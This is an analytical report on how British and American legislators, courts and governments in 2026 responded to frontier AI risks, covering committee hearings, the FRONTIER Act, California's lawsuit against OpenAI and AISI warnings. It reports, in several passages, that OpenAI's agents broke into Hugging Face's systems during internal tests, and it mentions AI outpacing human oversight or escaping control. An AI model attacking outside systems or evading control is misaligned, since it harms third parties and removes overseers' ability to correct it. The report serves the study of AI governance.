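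Narayan's letter of 23 September answered Liam Byrne of the business committee, not Onwurah. Narayan told him that ministers were still examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond. In the Commons, an MP asked a minister to replace voluntary commitments with enforceable standards. According to Westminster Brief, the minister repeated the government's usual argument that AI should be regulated at the point of use. The minister added that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government extend rules on illegal content to unregulated chatbots, and that AISI has put Britain at the international frontier. These may all be useful, but none would let an official stop a dangerous internal test.

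Narayan had also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people too often see a trade-off between adopting AI and keeping it safe, and that Britain can benefit from AI only if people trust it. If he is right, he has less reason to fear that a safety law would slow adoption. The government's better defence is that it has limited power over developers based abroad. Byrne's committee accepts that limit but still thinks Britain needs a law. Byrne has since said that the prime minister's principles on AI resemble many of those in the committee's report.

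In August 2026, five US senators wrote to the government about the voluntary pre-release review of AI models under Executive Order 14409. The order, issued in June, called for a framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

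This voluntary arrangement leaves accountability especially unclear. The company can say that officials saw the model and did not object, and officials can reply that they had no formal power to approve it. Yet the same government has shown that it can use a law written for exports to take a model off the market. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without that information, members of Congress could not easily tell whether the company or the government had failed if something went wrong.

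Developers' own warnings make governments' inaction harder to defend. Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that when an industry lobbies for its own regulation and says its products could cause catastrophe, there should be no more debate about whether the government should act. She proposes a bipartisan commission to decide how it should act, and cites the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

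The September 11 commission published its report almost three years after the attacks, and AI developers may release several generations of models in that much time. Baird partly addresses this delay by asking Congress to require some measures immediately, including independent reviewers who work inside the companies. A commission would be more useful for questions that take longer to settle, such as what kind of agency the United States needs.

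### Where the developers stand

OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Its paper *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that many of the pieces already exist: developers' voluntary commitments to the White House, tests by the federal body CAISI, the European Union's code of practice, cooperation with AISI, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The list includes both promises and laws. A federal framework would be stricter than what exists now if it turned the promises into duties, but weaker if it replaced the state laws with similar promises. OpenAI could describe either version as mandatory national rules. Members of Congress should ask which state duties would survive and what would happen to a company that failed a federal test.

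Anthropic has supported some binding rules for longer, from California's SB 53 to Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but its conduct is less consistent. It wants the law to control the pace of AI research, so it should expect legislators to need evidence about that pace. It has so far refused to give Byrne's committee that evidence.

When the European Union published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, Google signed it but warned that the code and the AI Act could slow Europe's development of AI. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond what the Act required. Both companies took these positions before the companies' models broke into other firms' systems. Byrne's description of "disarray" among the four witnesses in October suggests that the developers still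 had no common position.

All four have nevertheless accepted one set of commitments. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, they and other companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposes that Britain enforce these commitments, complaining that the country has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models".

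A developer would find it awkward to call its own promise unreasonable. But each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, so a law that only enforced those thresholds would reward the companies with the vaguest or most generous limits. Enforcement would work much better if the government also closed the business committee's gap on acceptable risk.

### Could existing law be enough?

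Some legislators think new duties would do more harm than good. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Harper supported common principles for AI but opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply the principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026).

There is a good case for this view. A financial regulator already knows how a bad lending decision harms a borrower. A new AI agency would have to learn the work of many such regulators and compete with AI companies for staff. Laws can also become outdated quickly. A bill drafted in July 2024 would probably have focused on chatbots and public releases, and might have missed agents that attack other companies during internal tests.

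Delay could also be expensive. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. It values this at up to £38 billion of extra output each year. The same calculation gives about £12 billion for the bottom of the range, which is still a substantial amount to risk with a badly written law.

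The committee replies that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This argument is only partly convincing, because people took up chatbots in huge numbers while the rules were voluntary. Trust may matter more to a hospital or a bank, which could face serious consequences if an AI agent went wrong. The committee also hopes Britain can sell its AI testing expertise to other countries, and mandatory testing would create customers for it.

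The cost also depends on whom the law covers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, which would be a small expense for a frontier developer but could ruin a start-up. A late release would probably cost a large developer much more than the audit. According to Parallel Parliament, another peer in the June debate argued that regulation need not conflict with growth, and noted that the government was already legislating across sectors on cybersecurity but hesitating to do the same for AI safety.

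The main problem with relying on existing regulators is that some dangers, like those in OpenAI's tests, don't fall within any sector. Criminal law is also a poor fit for them. Britain's basic hacking offence requires that a person intend to access a computer and know that the access is unauthorised. A developer whose model unexpectedly attacks someone meets neither condition, and nobody can prosecute the model. Harper's approach could work well for most uses of AI and still leave frontier developers' internal work uncovered.

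### What a court can decide afterwards

Courts can hold a company responsible before a new regulator exists. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case could partly answer the question Josh Hawley asked in September about who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

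Judges have long decided whether companies should have foreseen harm, and they can do so without a numerical limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI's own account contains evidence for both sides. The state can cite the warning signs in late May and the hasty return to testing in July. OpenAI can reply that the leaders involved did not know about the message board and that the agents exploited an unknown flaw.

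The lawsuit may also produce evidence that legislators could not get. In an American civil case, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath before trial. California's lawyers might therefore see the logs that OpenAI did not give House Democrats. The logs might still be kept from the public, because judges often keep commercially sensitive documents confidential and a settlement could end the case before trial.

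If California wins, OpenAI might have to pay or change its practices. Other developers, such as Google and Anthropic, would learn something about what a court considers careless, but the judgment would not set a deadline for them to report incidents or a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

Lawsuits are least useful against the largest dangers. A company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so once the possible damage exceeds that amount, the threat of being sued gives it no extra reason to be careful. A developer has no more to lose in court from a disaster costing ten times its value than from one costing exactly its value. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, the courts might no longer function, which would make suing impossible.

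## Does the questioning change what companies and governments do?

A legislative committee usually can't order a company to change its practices, as a court can. It can ask questions, publish the answers and make recommendations, but it relies on the company or the government to act. Political scientists have measured how often companies or governments then act for committees in general. Research on AI hearings so far includes a close study of the assumptions witnesses and senators made in the first ones.

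### What the Senate took for granted in 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined the six "Oversight of AI" hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, the series in which Altman and Amodei first testified. The subjects ranged from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes, and the last hearing was for industry insiders. In total, 21 people testified, and the recordings run 15 hours. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes.

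| How Leach classifies the witnesses | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Both academia and the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia only | 3 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |
| Researchers and former insiders at the last hearing | 4 |

Leach found that witnesses and senators shared three assumptions, one of which was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said at the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's caveat.

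Another assumption was that nobody could stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal noted that some experts wanted to pause development, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach calls the third assumption AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that serves American values and that light regulation is the American way. The head of Deep Media, a deepfake-detection company, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach.

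Leach infers that these beliefs helped the industry by making stricter options look impossible or un-American. Leach also rightly points out a contradiction in them, since industry witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that a badly designed law might stall it.

The evidence that senators got these ideas from the industry is weaker. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, four months before Dally did. At that hearing, Senator Chris Coons also spoke about promoting AI that strengthens democracy against the Chinese system, and the Deep Media witness did not appear until the fifth hearing. Lobbyists may have reached the senators earlier, but the quoted testimony cannot show that.

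Leach also overstates how much the industry dominated the witness list. In the paper's text, Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, with only eight of them in the industry alone. Three of those eight ran small companies that make or detect synthetic media, and their interests differ from OpenAI's. One of the two witnesses Leach counts as both academic and industry is Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a public letter calling for a pause.

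The study's main limitation is that Leach did not set out to measure whether the hearings changed any law or any company's conduct. It also covers only one subcommittee in one Congress and does not count how often each assumption came up. The word "misunderstandings" in its title implies that the witnesses' forecasts were hype, although by 2026 models were breaking into real companies on their own.

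In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license developers of powerful AI, which suggests that senators had not ruled out strict rules. Altman had suggested licensing to senators in May, so the industry's influence may have worked in favour of regulation at that point. Congress did not pass the proposal, and Altman later turned against licensing.

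### How often committees get their way

The best-known British figures come from *Selective Influence* (2011), in which the political scientists Meg Russell and Meghan Benton tracked the recommendations of seven Commons committees from 1997 to 2010. Governments accepted about 40% of them and implemented a similar share. When a committee asked for a significant policy change, it succeeded about a third of the time.

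An adoption rate of a third is higher than most people would guess, but it includes recommendations that ministers might have adopted anyway. It also predates reforms in 2010 that let MPs elect committee chairs, which probably made committees more independent of the government. Russell and Benton thought that counting recommendations missed much of the committees' influence, because officials often prepared a policy more carefully when they expected to defend it to MPs.

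The legal scholar Brian Feinstein compared failings by US federal agencies that Congress had examined at hearings with similar failings that it had not. Agencies were less likely to repeat the examined failings. That is encouraging for hearings in general, but agencies depend on Congress for their budgets and powers. OpenAI does not, so a hearing probably worries its managers less.

### The testing law that Britain did not pass

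At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not given that access to the UK's new AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The Commons science committee took up the problem in May, in its last report before the general election.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, at "suggestions" that the institute had been unable to test some models. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and publish its reasons. It also called the £10 million that ministers had promised regulators "clearly insufficient" compared with the resources of the companies they would regulate.

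Labour won the election after promising binding regulation in its manifesto, which it published about two weeks after the committee's report. Labour had already chosen the policy before the committee reported, so the timing doesn't show that the report influenced it. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, had said in February 2024 that a Labour government would force AI companies to share their test results.

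Kyle became technology secretary, and in November 2024 he said he would legislate within a year. The law would have made the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and given the institute more independence from ministers. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By June they wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, and had effectively dropped the narrow one on testing. The government had introduced neither bill by October 2026.

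It did not name the developers either, and twenty months after the committee asked, the AI minister was still refusing to say which companies had cooperated. The public learned of the next apparent refusal by a developer through the Financial Times. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* records that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned the prime minister in September 2026 about the newspaper's report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

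The committee identified a real weakness more than two years early but got neither the names nor the law. Its own report made inaction a little easier, because ministers who waited could say they were following part of its advice. The report endorsed the existing approach of regulating AI sector by sector, and asked ministers only to be ready to legislate if regulators turned out to lack powers.

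AISI was slow to respond to at least one request from Parliament. The Commons business committee asked to meet it in July 2026, and on 7 September wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. De Zoete gave evidence in October.

### The prime minister's evidence

The business committee published its report on the ten gaps in Britain's rules on 18 November 2026. Twelve days later Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, and Liam Byrne asked him about AI systems that improve themselves. Burnham could read from a letter he had received the day before from AISI's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

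The directors told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development, though they were highly uncertain how far it would go. They believed, also with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

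That article also attributes to AISI the view that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment on a passage he had just read out. This matters because AISI's authority comes from its testing, and its directors had been more guarded than the prime minister.

Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. At the eight-month rate, the tasks become nearly three times as long in a year, compared with more than five times as long at a five-month rate.

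Burnham then set out four principles. The table compares them with the business committee's demands and the measures in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

| Burnham's principle | Nearest demand from the business committee | What the government offered |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | Enforceable containment, and a power to halt deployment | International standards that AISI will draft for discussion |
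| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Mandatory incident reporting | A request that companies be transparent and responsible |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Independent verification, and a legal power to obtain models | AISI's help with evaluations, for companies that want it |
| AI is a force for good, out of the hands of bad actors | No close match | Part of a £500 million fund for AI testing and cyber defence |

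Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. His office's announcement does not include an AI safety bill, a date for one or a power for AISI to demand a model. The only bill it mentions, on cybersecurity, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so it mainly covers the victims of attacks rather than AI developers.

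Other ministers soon clarified the order in which the government would act. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common international safeguards before it introduces dedicated legislation at home. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026).

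Reynolds is right about work done abroad, as the committee had accepted, but Britain could still require companies that operate in the country to report incidents and share test results. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. If his government waits for the summit before drafting a bill, a British law could hardly take effect before 2028.

The committee's report may have helped officials word the principles, but each of the other possible causes looks stronger. Byrne told Burnham that the principles "echo a lot of the principles" in the report, and they do on transparency and independent checks. But Burnham credited AISI, other national leaders and his recent conversations with the companies. He had also promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. In the week before he spoke, a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted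 forced the work and pensions department to take services offline.

Parliament's effect on the timing is clearer. Burnham knew he would face the committee chairs on 30 November, and he said it "felt right" to begin the conversation in front of them. The government published AISI's letter the same afternoon. Without the hearing, ministers might have kept the letter private or published it later.

The government refused when MPs asked for more than principles. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham in September to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. They also asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government rejected the bill but is now pursuing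 a less restrictive G20 agreement. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had already described a government that wanted to lead other countries but was struggling to agree how far its own rules should go.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would turn several of the August questions into legal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements: risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. These duties would depend on the developer's size. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules.

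Obernolte introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but most of the bill's contents were probably settled before the attack became public. The sponsors had taken the bill from a broader one, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

The attack did affect what members wanted to add to the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking new language on containing models. He also wanted a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. Subramanyam had signed the House Democrats' letter to OpenAI two weeks earlier. OpenAI had not yet answered, so the attack must have persuaded him.

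The bill's duty to report incidents would matter most if it covered cases like this one. Goyal and colleagues point out that California defines a critical incident too narrowly to have required a report of the attack. A federal law that copied the definition would not require reports of such attacks either, and it might also stop states from requiring them.

On 16 September Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the bill, joined Don Beyer of Virginia in a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which she announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next day Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, largely controls which bills get there, and he favoured light regulation. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before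 3 January 2027, the bill will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### Theatre, expertise and the agenda

Critics often call hearings theatre, and members do have a reason to perform. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park has found that House members who grandstand more in hearings tend to do better at the next election. A senator who asks each witness for a five-word answer on how to beat China is unlikely to learn anything about AI containment. But a company that would ignore a private letter from one legislator may prepare carefully for a public hearing, because a bad answer will be on the news that evening.

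The complaint that members lack expertise is partly fair. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has since taken on some of that work, but members still rely heavily on witnesses and outside groups to explain AI. Mistakes can weaken a member's questioning, as when Byrne misdescribed METR's report in his one question to the prime minister about Anthropic's redactions.

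Members do not need to know how to train a model to ask when a company received an alert and who decided to carry on. The House Democrats' 23 questions to OpenAI were better than those most experts could have asked in a live hearing, because the Democrats' staff had time to read the company's documents. Lack of preparation is a bigger problem than lack of scientific training, and much easier to fix.

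Leach's worry that companies set the agenda applies less well to 2026 than to 2023. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI limited its outside investigators to seven questions agreed in advance. It could not limit Congress's questions this way, although it could still decide which ones to answer. By 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a pause, which Senator Blumenthal had dismissed as unrealistic in 2023.

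The companies still have influence, and some of them now use it to ask for government action. Burnham said of people in the leading labs that "even they are becoming worried". MPs should take that warning seriously, since these people see unreleased models. MPs should also notice that the long international negotiation Burnham chose would burden the companies very little in the meantime.

A hearing creates a record that can be used later. Senators could challenge Altman in 2025 because they had a transcript of his 2023 testimony. Public commitments are also harder to abandon quietly, though a witness can still abandon one openly without penalty, as Altman did.

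Hearings can protect dissenters too. Witnesses cannot be sued in a British court over evidence they give to a parliamentary committee, and Parliament made it a crime in 1892 to punish them for giving evidence. These protections do not bind courts in California, where most of the relevant employers are. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler had left OpenAI and criticised it publicly well before they spoke to MPs in October. The protection would matter much more to someone who still worked at a developer, but no current employee testified against an employer that day.

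### Changes that came before the questions

Developers made several of their most important changes before any legislator asked for them. In July 2026, OpenAI began halting its test runs and Anthropic began searching its own records, both more than a week before the first letter from a House subcommittee. After Vox reported in May 2024 on agreements that stopped former OpenAI staff from criticising the company, OpenAI gave up enforcing them. Senators didn't write to the company about its employment practices until July.

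The Sacramento hearing may have contributed to OpenAI's request for a stricter California law, but the company was also dealing with the aftermath of the attack and preparing a model it thought might be dangerous. It is harder to tell whether questions from legislators influenced Anthropic's change of mind about what its models had believed. The change came a month after House Democrats asked about re-running the tests, but Anthropic may already have planned those experiments.

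Questioning has had its clearest effect on what the public knows. Anthropic wrote its letter of 24 August, and OpenAI its incomplete reply, because members of Congress asked for them. Casar could list nine missing answers only because he had a written reply to compare with the questions.

Some of the questioning's influence would leave no trace, as Russell and Benton found among British officials. A manager who expects to explain a decision to Congress may make a safer one and never mention why. By July 2026, OpenAI's managers had seen three years of hearings, yet they let testing resume within days of an outage they did not fully understand. Those hearings had mostly been about products, jobs and China, so the managers had little reason to expect questions about an internal test.
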